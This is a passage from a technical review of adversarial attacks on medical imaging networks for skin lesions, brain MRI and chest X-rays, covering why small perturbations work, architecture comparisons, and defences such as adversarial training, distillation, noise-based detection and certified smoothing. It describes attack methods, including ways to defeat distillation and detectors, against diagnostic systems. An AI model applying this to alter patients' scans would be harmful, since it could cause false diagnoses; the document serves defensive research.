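The white-box results seem to overstate the networks' robustness. BrainNeXt-152 lost only about 22% of its accuracy on full-size images under FGSM at ε = 0.03, and the worst white-box result for a Dilation network was about 63%. PGD reduced the accuracy of skin classifiers to 0% at smaller budgets. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) reported that PGD and a close variant changed 93–100% of predictions with budgets of 0.001 to 0.01. Those tests covered chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI, with the brain images divided into tumour and healthy. The gradients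 of Deem and colleagues' networks may have misled the attacks, and AutoAttack would be a good way to check.

### Recent work near segmentation

New attacks on BraTS or whole-brain segmentation networks seem to be rare, although attack methods for photographs have advanced. *TsallisPGD* (2026) changes the weight of each pixel's gradient as the attack proceeds. It had the best average rank among recent segmentation attacks across 21 settings, all on everyday photographs and street scenes. Each attack in that comparison ran for 300 steps, compared with 5 in Daza and colleagues' main tests and 20 in Malik and colleagues'. Current results on 3D scans therefore probably overstate the Dice scores that networks would keep against a determined attacker.

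Some researchers study tumour segmentation failures that occur without an attacker. In *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, Le, Tran and Le (2026) look for segmentation maps that need an expert's review when a network is applied to scans from a different source. They replace certain statistics inside the network with those from training scans and measure how much the tumour outline changes. Combined with the network's own uncertainty, this measure detected failures better on average than the other methods they tried, including an ensemble of separately trained networks. They did not test it on adversarial examples.

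An attacker could also interfere before segmentation begins. Many scanners record incomplete data to shorten the examination, and a network can fill in the rest to produce the image. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes how small changes to the input of two such networks made false structures appear in the image. In brain scans, these tended to look like sulci, the grooves in the brain's surface. They were less severe than those in knee scans, but a segmentation network given such an image would label anatomy that the patient doesn't have.

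## Why small changes work and whether network design matters

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because neural networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way. Until then, researchers had mostly attributed them to overfitting or to the networks' complicated, non-linear behaviour. The linear explanation explains well why random noise has little effect in most attack experiments. It doesn't predict which networks are easiest to attack, and studies of medical networks have reached different conclusions about whether larger and deeper ones are harder to attack.

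### How tiny changes add up

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means melanoma. An attacker who moves every value by ε, each in the direction set by the sign of its weight, shifts the total by

shift = ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, with its 150,528 values, weights of average size 0.001 and ε = 4/255 give a shift of about 2.4. If the total is a logit and the classifier gave melanoma a probability of 0.90, the logit was about 2.2. The attack pushes it just below zero, the probability falls to about 0.46, and the diagnosis changes.

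Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half raise the total and half lower it. If the weights are all of similar size, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.006, and the probability stays at 0.90. The attack shifts the total √n times as much, which is 388 times here. Random noise would have to change each value by about 1,550 steps to have the same effect, and the scale has only 255.

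*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this result to non-linear classifiers whose class borders are flat enough near the image. It also covers attackers who can combine only some of the possible directions of change. An attacker limited to a randomly chosen 1% of the directions needs a change about 10 times as long as the shortest change that would work with all directions available, but still far shorter than random noise would have to be.

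This explains why random noise did much less harm than universal patterns of the same length in Hirano and colleagues' tests on skin lesions. It also explains why Xie and colleagues' attack stopped working after they shuffled it, because the same values no longer lined up with the network's weights.

In the 2018 comparison, SegNet lost 25 Dice points to plain noise, which is harder to explain this way. The noise matched the attacks only in visual similarity, so it may have been larger than the adversarial changes. Most networks also contain rectifiers, which replace negative values with zero. Noise that averages zero in the image no longer averages zero after a rectifier, so its effects can build up from layer to layer.

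Training on noisy images is a poor defence for the same reason. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. After training with random noise of the same maximum size as the FGSM changes, it misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

The linear argument also helps explain transfer attacks. A change does harm if it points even partly along the target's gradient, so an attacker doesn't need the exact weights. Networks trained for the same task also tend to learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

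### Where the linear explanation falls short

The networks in two studies did not behave linearly under attack. In Malik and colleagues' tests on abdominal scans, PGD's extra steps lowered one network's Dice score by another 40 points. They would not have helped against a linear network, because FGSM would already be the best possible attack within its budget. Attia and Mukherjee's skin classifiers recovered accuracy when the FGSM budget grew, which could not happen with a linear classifier. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that both results can occur because the border between classes near a typical image looks flat in some directions and sharply curved in others.

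Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the argument even for linear classifiers. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change, but it also adds more terms to the clean total. In the example above, suppose every value in a melanoma image lay 0.1 on the melanoma side of the border. The clean total would be about 15, and a shift of 2.4 would not change the classification.

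They tested this by enlarging handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels per side. A linear classifier had the same 2.7% error rate at both sizes, and fooling it on 99% of the digits took nearly the same change per pixel. They also built a task in which one half of each image was random noise and the other half was black or white. The classifier learned to ignore the noisy half, and only visibly recolouring the other half could change its answer.

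One explanation is that a classifier is vulnerable when its decision boundary tilts so that it runs close to the real images. This can happen when the classifier gives weight to patterns that barely vary in the training set. These weights hardly affect accuracy on ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit them by adding the patterns to an image.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found that some of these fragile patterns carry real information about the diagnosis. They used five sets of small medical images, none of them skin photographs or brain scans, and proceeded as follows:

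1. Train a network on the ordinary images.
2. Choose a random wrong class for each training image and run PGD with ε = 4/255 until the network outputs that class.
3. Relabel each altered image with the wrong class. To a person, the whole set now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on this set and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new network could only have learned from the patterns that PGD had added. Its balanced accuracy was 59% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Making a network rely less on such patterns lowered accuracy on the tissue slides by 12 points, so developers who want the highest score on a standard test set have a reason to let networks use them.

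Mathematicians have also proved that a network can be vulnerable before it has learned anything. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks with random weights, whose output is one number with a sign that decides the class. They show that three things are very likely for any given image:

- The output is no larger than some constant a.
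- The gradient has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so it keeps a length of at least 2C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. They also show that a single gradient step is enough with a probability of at least 95%. As images get larger, this distance stays about the same while the length of the image vector grows, so the change becomes smaller relative to the image.

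The proof holds only for networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it excludes the standard rectifier. It also doesn't apply to trained networks, but it makes the vulnerability of so many different designs less surprising.

Researchers haven't agreed on why small changes to an image can fool a network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and a small change can disturb many of them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the very high dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class.

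### Are medical networks easier to attack?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, argued that medical networks are more vulnerable than networks for everyday photographs. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it further on three two-class medical tasks. The skin task, classifying lesions as benign or malignant, had 18,438 training images and 533 test images.

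They ran four white-box attacks: FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM), and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW). BIM is PGD without the random starting point. CW narrows the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. The table gives accuracy at ε = 1/255.

| Attack | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
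| BIM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| CW | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

The dermoscopy accuracy figures under attack correspond to whole numbers of images only if they are percentages of the 467 images that the network had labelled correctly. On that basis, the network still labelled 140 of them correctly under FGSM, two under PGD, and one each under BIM and CW. The changes to the images may also have been smaller than they appear. Ma and colleagues scaled colour values to between −1 and 1, and if ε refers to that scale, the attacks changed each value by only half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

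In the same study, adding classes to the chest X-ray task lowered accuracy under attack. With ε = 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM was 16% with two classes, 10% with three and 3% with four. Clean accuracy fell proportionally much less, from 94% to 84%. A seven-class skin network may therefore be easier to attack than one that only separates benign from malignant.

These experiments show that medical networks are very easy to attack, but not that they are easier to attack than other networks. For everyday photographs, Ma and colleagues took a benchmark of more than 8/255 from an earlier paper, and that figure is for targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen label, often out of a thousand. Their own attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. A fair comparison would run the same untargeted attacks on both kinds of network.

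One of their two explanations is that medical images are full of texture. They drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the loss responds to each pixel, and found that the sensitive area was much larger in some medical images than in everyday photographs. This would matter under the linear argument because FGSM's effect depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels. But they showed maps for only a few images and didn't report that sum for whole datasets. They also concede that everyday photographs can have complex textures.

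They give more weight to the other explanation, that ResNet-50 is too large for medical tasks. Its middle layers responded to medical images with simple patterns, which suggested that a smaller network would be enough. They then altered images in two directions at once, one computed from the network's own gradient and one from separately trained networks, and plotted the loss for changes of up to 8/255. The loss rose steeply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around everyday ones.

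A steep loss means that small changes to an image can greatly worsen the network's predictions, so the plots describe the vulnerability without showing its cause. Ma and colleagues tested only ResNet-50. To show that its size causes the vulnerability, they would have had to compare it with smaller networks trained on the same images.

### Detecting altered images

Ma and colleagues also found that simple detectors could identify adversarial images. They trained several on clean and adversarial images, using values from inside the network. One detector used the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. Another, based on kernel density, measured how closely an image's logits resembled those of training images from the same class.

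Both detectors had an AUROC above 98% for every attack on all three tasks. Other detectors did worse on dermoscopy, and one scored only 65% against FGSM. On everyday photographs, these kinds of detectors often score below 80% against some attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attacks draw the network's attention away from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image, which leaves unusual values in the deeper layers.

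A detector trained on FGSM examples alone reached 100% against the other three attacks. That score is probably too high, because this test used the same underlying images for training and testing. The main dermoscopy results come from at most 107 test images, too few to measure the very low false-alarm rate a clinic would need, since nearly all its images would be genuine. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) also note in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* that attackers who know about a defence can often design attacks that defeat it.

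### A test of simpler networks

*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness for medical images* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) made the comparison that Ma and colleagues had left out. The researchers trained four ResNets with 8 to 50 layers and CBR-LargeT, a plain network with five convolutional layers, all from random weights. They trained each network ten times on different random splits of the data, which few other studies of medical attacks have done.

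The attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD, aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table shows accuracy under PGD, with the standard deviation over the ten runs. The perturbation budgets appear to be in units of 1/255.

| Network | Dermoscopy, clean | Dermoscopy, ε = 0.1 | Chest X-rays, ε = 1 | Retinal scans, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.4% | 92.6 ± 1.7% | 88.4 ± 2.3% | 78.4 ± 10.7% |
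| ResNet-8 | 95.5% | 53.3 ± 10.6% | 15.1 ± 10.0% | 55.9 ± 8.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 95.0% | 38.2 ± 7.7% | 7.1 ± 9.3% | 35.2 ± 9.3% |
| ResNet-32 | 95.1% | 41.8 ± 15.8% | 0.4 ± 0.6% | 38.0 ± 8.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.2% | 43.6 ± 14.9% | 0.8 ± 1.2% | 36.1 ± 11.6% |

CBR-LargeT's lead is far too large to be due to chance. ResNet-8 also did better than the deeper ResNets on all three tasks. But on two of the tasks, dermoscopy and retinal scans, the differences between ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-50 are smaller than the spread between runs.

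CBR-LargeT has about 8.5 million weights, while ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 have fewer than half a million each in their usual versions, yet Rodriguez and colleagues call CBR-LargeT the least complex network. Its first layer has 32 filters of 7 by 7, and the number of filters doubles in each later layer. CBR-LargeT has fewer layers, much larger filters and no skip connections, and any of these could explain its lead.

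Rodriguez and colleagues describe about 17,800 dermoscopy images from HAM10000, which contains only 10,015. The set probably includes altered copies, and a random split could put copies of one lesion in both the training and the test data. Such overlap may explain why clean accuracy was above 95%. The published clean averages of the four ResNets are also identical for dermoscopy and retinal scans, which is probably a copying error.

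To explain their result, the researchers compared saliency maps and found that CBR-LargeT's sensitive areas lay mostly on the diseased region, while ResNet-50's were scattered. They also plotted the networks' internal representations in two dimensions and found that ResNet-50's images lay closer to the border between classes. Reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances, as they acknowledge, so the plots are weak evidence.

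Training the ResNets on adversarial examples changed the order. ResNet-8 was then the most robust on dermoscopy and chest X-rays, but ResNet-50 was the most robust on retinal scans, with 68% against 47% for ResNet-8. This test did not include CBR-LargeT.

### Why the studies disagree

Paschali and colleagues attributed greater robustness to depth and dense connections, and Dong and colleagues repeat the claim about depth in their survey. Results on everyday images partly support a benefit from size. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three designs at ten widths each, keeping depth fixed, and found that the wider networks were more robust under both PGD and AutoAttack. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also found that larger networks tended to be more robust within a family of designs, but size was a poor predictor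 of robustness across families. Wang and Xu found almost no link between size and robustness in their four segmentation networks.

These studies all compare networks of different sizes, but they define size differently. Gupta and colleagues changed width, Rodriguez and colleagues changed the number of layers, and the networks in the 2018 comparison differed in nearly every respect. A wide, shallow network such as CBR-LargeT could do well in both later experiments, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do.

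Differences in clean accuracy can also change a ranking, as they did for InceptionV3 in 2018. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing networks with nearly equal clean scores.

The choice of budget matters even more. With a small enough budget every network keeps its accuracy, and with a large enough one nearly every ordinary network loses it, so differences between designs appear only at budgets in between. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budgets in their main table to show the widest gap between the best and worst networks, which for dermoscopy meant a tenth of a colour step. The typical change in Hirano and colleagues' universal patterns was more than 60 times larger, and all seven of their skin classifiers failed about equally often. Changes that large could hide a difference like the one Rodriguez and colleagues found.

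Pretraining affects comparisons based on transfer attacks. In tests on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides, Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks transferred much better when both networks had been pretrained on everyday photographs, even if their designs differed. All three skin classifiers in the 2018 comparison were pretrained, so their scores partly reflect what they still shared with the source networks. White-box attacks don't depend on such similarities. On chest X-rays with a budget of 1, ResNet-50 fell to 0.8% without pretraining (Rodriguez and colleagues) and to 0% with it (Ma and colleagues), though the two groups used different images.

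The evidence for dense connections also depends on transfer attacks. DenseNet's lead in the 2018 brain tests was much smaller when the attacks came from another DenseNet. On skin lesions, Hirano and colleagues' white-box patterns worked slightly better against both DenseNets they tested than against most other designs.

Weak attacks may also explain some of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues blame them for many of the conflicting claims about size, and checked their own attacks for known faults. Rodriguez and colleagues did not report such checks. On dermoscopy, 20 steps of PGD lowered CBR-LargeT's accuracy by only 0.2 points more than one FGSM step did. The loss may be almost linear over such a short distance, but misleading gradients could produce the same result. A query-only attack would help distinguish these explanations.

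Rodriguez and colleagues advise medical developers who can't build defences to choose the smallest network that performs well enough. Among their ResNets, the fairest test of that advice, going from 50 layers to 8 raised accuracy on attacked dermoscopy images from 44% to 53%. The attack changed each colour value so little that saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image would have erased the changes.

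## Experiments with defences

Rodriguez and colleagues' advice to choose a small network is meant for developers who can't build defences. Those who can usually turn to adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Dong and colleagues write its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(F(x + r), y) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The average runs over the training images. For each batch, the program first handles the inner maximum by running an attack, usually PGD, to find changes r that raise the loss as far as possible. It then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those altered images.

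Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps computes eleven, so a network that normally trains in a day needs about eleven days. 3D scans require even more computation, which is why Daza and colleagues used the faster "free" version of adversarial training for ROG. Adversarial training also usually lowers clean accuracy, because the network has to stop using patterns that are informative but easy to alter.

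The method needs a strong inner attack. If the attack is weak, a network can lower its training loss by making its gradients misleading, and a better attack can still find adversarial examples. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) also warns that a network trained on one attack can overfit to it.

Mouton and colleagues tested adversarial training on five sets of medical images. Under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, their ordinary networks had a balanced accuracy of 0% on all five sets, while the adversarially trained networks kept 57–74%. On every set, the adversarially trained network scored 6 to 19 points lower under attack than on clean images.

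### Five defended skin-lesion classifiers

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared five network designs with and without adversarial training. They used 3,297 dermatoscopic images from the ISIC Archive, 1,800 benign and 1,497 malignant, and kept 660 for testing. The defended networks trained for 50 epochs on ten-step PGD examples with ε = 2/255. The test attacks used ε = 4/255, and PGD ran for 20 steps.

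The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the AUROC and the last column. The last column shows how many of the roughly 300 malignant test lesions each network classified correctly on clean images, calculated from the network's accuracy and F1 score.

| Network | Training | Clean | Clean AUROC | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack (part) | Malignant found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Standard | 88.9 | 0.967 | 65.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 269 |
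| ResNet50 | Adversarial | 60.2 | 0.452 | 82.7 | 66.2 | 27.9 | 74 |
| DenseNet121 | Standard | 89.6 | 0.958 | 47.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 260 |
| DenseNet121 | Adversarial | 70.2 | 0.673 | 85.6 | 64.7 | 47.0 | 112 |
| MobileNetV2 | Standard | 85.2 | 0.938 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 245 |
| MobileNetV2 | Adversarial | 70.2 | 0.889 | 66.4 | 19.9 | 0.15 | 109 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Standard | 88.0 | 0.954 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 265 |
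| EfficientNet-B2 | Adversarial | 46.5 | 0.393 | 80.8 | 46.1 | 7.4 | 250 |
| ConvNeXt | Standard | 87.7 | 0.964 | 61.7 | 15.2 | 12.7 | 279 |
| ConvNeXt | Adversarial | 82.3 | 0.920 | 81.2 | 78.6 | 73.8 | 262 |

Without a defence, four of the networks lost nearly all their accuracy under the strongest attack, and ConvNeXt kept 12.7%. With adversarial training, ConvNeXt kept 73.8% and lost only 5.5 points on clean images. DenseNet121 came next with 47.0%, and MobileNetV2 labelled one of the 660 images correctly. Neethunath and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with large filters and other features borrowed from transformers, is much easier to defend than networks built for speed.

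Adversarial training made four of the five networks much worse at classifying ordinary images. Of about 300 malignant lesions, ResNet50 detected 269 before the training and 74 afterwards. DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 each missed more than 180 after the training. EfficientNet-B2 still detected 250, but only because it labelled most images malignant, including about 303 of the 360 benign ones. Labelling every lesion benign would have given an accuracy of 54.5%, eight points higher than EfficientNet-B2 achieved after the training.

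### Why accuracy should not rise under attack

After adversarial training, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 all scored higher under FGSM than on clean images. EfficientNet-B2 scored 46.5% on clean images and 80.8% under FGSM. ResNet50 also scored higher under PGD than on clean images.

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so any image that the network already mislabels still counts as wrong. A careful evaluator therefore attacks only the images that the network labels correctly, or keeps the original image whenever the attack doesn't worsen the result. The defended ResNet50 labelled 397 clean images correctly, but 546 under FGSM. At least 149 images must have gone from wrong to right, although the attack was meant to push them away from their correct labels.

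The clean AUROC values are also suspect. Guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and would rarely score as low as EfficientNet-B2's 0.393 on 660 images. A network that can't rank clean lesions better than chance could not correctly diagnose 81% of altered ones from the lesions alone. Either the attack added information about the correct diagnosis to the images, or the two scores came from different set-ups.

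An attack can reveal the correct label to the network, a problem called label leakage. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and in a two-class task the resulting pattern for "malignant" is the exact negative of the pattern for "benign". A network trained mostly on altered images can learn to classify the pattern instead of the lesion. Such a network would do well under FGSM and badly on clean images, as these three did. A tester could check for this by computing FGSM with the network's predicted label instead of the correct one.

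A fault in batch normalisation is at least as plausible. This operation rescales values inside the network using their mean and spread, which it takes from the current batch during training and from stored averages when the network is in use. If a program measures clean accuracy with stored averages that training has distorted, but runs the attacks in training mode, accuracy can appear to rise under attack. The four networks with large clean losses all use batch normalisation in their standard form. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation, which stores no averages, and is the only one with believable scores. The ranking of designs may therefore partly reflect a programming fault.

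AutoAttack's usual program attacks only images that the network initially labels correctly, so its scores never exceed clean accuracy and can't reveal either fault.

### How far to trust the ConvNeXt result

ConvNeXt's accuracy after adversarial training falls from 82.3% to 81.2%, 78.6% and 73.8% as the attacks get stronger. The total drop of 8.5 percentage points is similar to the drops in Mouton and colleagues' experiments.

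Neethunath and colleagues call their test AutoAttack, but they ran only APGD-CE and Square Attack. APGD-DLR needs at least three classes, so they had a good reason to leave it out, but they could have run FAB or a version of APGD that attacks the gap between the two logits. The missing attacks might make little difference for a sound network, but they could remove most of the remaining accuracy if the network's gradients are misleading.

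The undefended ConvNeXt still scored 12.7% under attack, whereas the other four networks here fell to 0.3% or less. Xu and colleagues' white-box attack with the same budget reduced an undefended melanoma network to 0%. ConvNeXt may be naturally a little more robust, but the attack may also have worked less well on this design, in which case 73.8% is too high.

They trained each network once, because adversarial training took so much computation. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained undefended ResNets ten times each, accuracy under attack on dermoscopy had a standard deviation of 8 to 16 points. ConvNeXt's 27-point lead over DenseNet121 is larger than that, but not large enough to be conclusive from one run of each.

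In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), adversarial training restored a vision transformer's accuracy on altered images of skin disease to 90.0%. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) found that the best compromise on ISIC skin-lesion images was to combine adversarial training with input sanitization, which cleans each image before the network sees it. Dong and colleagues warn that cleaning medical images is riskier than cleaning everyday photographs, because the informative part may cover only a few pixels.

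### Adversarial training and distillation on brain tumours

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation*, tested two defences on tumour segmentation. They trained a 3D U-Net on four MRI sequences from 283 BraTS 2017 patients, with 20% of the data held back for testing. Their three attacks all used Dice loss:

- FGSM changed every voxel by 5% of the scan's maximum intensity, or about 13/255.
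- Iterative FGSM took ten steps of 0.5%, so it had the same total budget.
- Targeted iterative FGSM tried to label the whole scan as dead or non-enhancing tumour.

The table gives the undefended network's mean Dice score for the whole tumour, the tumour core and the enhancing part, which brightens after contrast injection.

| Attack | Whole tumour | Core | Enhancing part | Structural similarity |
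|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.821 | 0.668 | – |
| FGSM | 0.549 | 0.561 | 0.370 | 0.646 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.393 | 0.342 | 0.230 | 0.470 |
| Targeted iterative FGSM | 0.486 | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.735 |

Liu and colleagues describe the changes as visually subtle, but the structural similarity scores were below the 0.97 to 0.99 range that Paschali and colleagues had kept for their altered images, which suggests the changes were not so subtle.

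For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues used one-step FGSM examples together with the clean scans. This takes two forward and two backward passes per batch, far fewer than PGD training.

The other defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network of the same design to copy the first one's probabilities. Both networks divide their logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ/T).

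Suppose two classes have logits of 4 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first class has a probability of 0.98, and at a temperature of 20 it has 0.55. The softer labels also give the second network more information about which other classes the first network considered likely. Training on them is meant to make the second network's output change more smoothly as the image changes. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 5,000 and raised the number of epochs from 100 to 400 because high temperatures slowed learning.

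The next table compares Dice scores on clean scans with scores under FGSM at ε = 0.05. Each cell gives the clean score first.

| Defence | Whole tumour | Core | Enhancing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 / 0.676 | 0.826 / 0.467 | 0.670 / 0.380 |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 0.893 / 0.741 | 0.820 / 0.603 | 0.672 / 0.506 |
| Distillation, T = 5,000 | 0.885 / 0.809 | 0.810 / 0.713 | 0.660 / 0.583 |
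| Adversarial training, ε = 0.01 | 0.887 / 0.803 | 0.801 / 0.639 | 0.637 / 0.525 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.05 | 0.880 / 0.803 | 0.796 / 0.686 | 0.656 / 0.531 |

Both defences recovered much of the lost Dice score and lowered the score on clean scans only slightly. Training on scans with random noise also helped, but less than adversarial training.

On clean images, the undefended network scores 0.748 for the whole tumour in the first table and 0.890 in the second. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so scores from the two tables can't be compared directly.

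They conclude that distillation was significantly better than adversarial training, but their reported p-values seem to come from tests of each defence against no defence, and not of one defence against the other. At ε = 0.1, adversarial training with the same budget had the highest Dice score for the whole tumour, 0.765 against 0.758 for distillation at T = 5,000. Distillation's lead was clearer for the core and the enhancing part.

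The study tested both defences only against FGSM, the one-step attack. It did not test them against its own iterative attack, which had cut the undefended network's Dice for the core by 58%, compared with 32% for FGSM.

### How stronger attacks broke distillation

Distillation's apparent success may come from gradient masking. To give a class a probability of 0.98 at T = 20, the second network needs a gap of 80 between the logits, instead of 4 at T = 1. The standard procedure resets T to 1 after training. With a gap of 80, the gradient then nearly vanishes, as it did in the network that Croce and Hein rescaled, leaving no useful direction for FGSM.

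An attacker can avoid this by taking the gradient from the logits, before the softmax. *Towards Adversarial Robustness for Multi-Mode Data through Metric Learning* reports that the Carlini–Wagner attack bypassed defensive distillation in this way. It also reports that Liu and colleagues' other defence, training on FGSM examples, failed against BIM and against FGSM with a random starting point.

In the BraTS experiment, robustness rose with temperature and then levelled off. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, but so could a smoother network. Repeating the iterative attack on the logits would show which is responsible. Until then, the Dice scores of 0.7 and 0.8 are upper limits on performance under attack, and the true values may be much lower.

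### Detecting altered scans by adding noise

A detector tries to flag altered images without changing the network. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska rely on the fact that an adversarial change needs many small shifts to act together. Random noise disrupts this combination but has little effect on an ordinary image.

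Their detector works as follows:

1. Record the network's output for the image.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03, or 8 steps out of 255, and record the output again.
3. Repeat with fresh noise, eight times in all, and take the median.
4. Flag the image if the output has changed by more than twice the standard deviation of the changes in clean images.

They tested the detector on networks that classify brain MRI images as tumour or healthy. The first number in each cell is the percentage of altered images that the detector flagged, and the second is the percentage of clean images that it flagged by mistake.

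| Attack | ResNet50V2 | InceptionV3 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.2 / 3.0 | 97.9 / 2.6 | 90.2 / 2.2 |
| BIM | 98.3 / 2.0 | 98.7 / 1.9 | 93.4 / 2.3 |
| PGD | 98.3 / 2.8 | 98.8 / 1.7 | 94.6 / 2.5 |
| DeepFool | 99.8 / 1.1 | 96.8 / 0.9 | 98.3 / 1.9 |

Average detection was 92–99% on chest X-rays and 89–94% on retinal photographs, depending on the network. The method needs no training, unlike Ma and colleagues' detectors.

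A false-alarm rate of 2% is still a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 brain scans and someone has altered 10. At ResNet50V2's average rates, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 220 genuine scans, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false.

The detection rates also come from favourable conditions. The researchers removed images that the network had misclassified before the attack, and discarded failed attacks. When they included failed attacks in one chest X-ray test, detection fell to 86.1%. They also tried several noise strengths for each network and chose the best, apparently using the same images as for the final scores.

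More importantly, each attack stopped as soon as the label changed, so the altered images lay just across the border between classes, where a little noise could push them back. An attacker could keep going until the network was confident in the wrong label. An attacker who knew about the detector could also add random noise at every PGD step and follow the average gradient to find a change that survives noise. The researchers say that nobody can craft such an adaptive attack, but they don't report trying to make one.

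### Certified segmentation with randomized smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the output. Randomized smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee, works with any network design. It runs the network on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no change with a total length below

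R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 0.75 gives 0.67. The program can only estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%, rather than certainty.

For segmentation, every pixel needs its own guarantee. The SegCertify method from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) certifies all the pixels together and corrects for the large number of simultaneous tests. Some pixels, especially along borders, change label with the noise added during smoothing. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains that SegCertify abstains on a pixel if the probability of its top class is below a threshold.

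Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied smoothing to skin-lesion segmentation. Noise makes an ordinary segmentation network less accurate, so they first passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. They used 100 noisy copies per image and a threshold of 0.75. Their data came from ISIC 2018 and comprised 2,694 dermatoscopic images, 20% of which were used for testing.

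The table shows certified Dice scores. The third column shows how much each colour value would change, in units of 1/255, if an attacker spread the certified length evenly over a 384 by 512 pixel image, assuming colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Noise σ | Certified length R | Even change per value | SegCertify | With diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 steps | 0.79 | 0.85 |
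| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.11 steps | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.22 steps | 0.00 | 0.77 |

A certified Dice of 0.77 is high, but the guarantee covers only very small total changes to the image. The image has 589,824 colour values, so an attack that changes each one by ε = 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 12, which is 18 times the largest certified norm. The guarantee would cover a large change to a single pixel, but not the attacks in most skin-lesion experiments.

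The Dice scores also leave out the pixels on which the method abstained, apparently 3–6% of the image. In the examples shown, these pixels lie mostly along the edge of the lesion, where errors are most likely.

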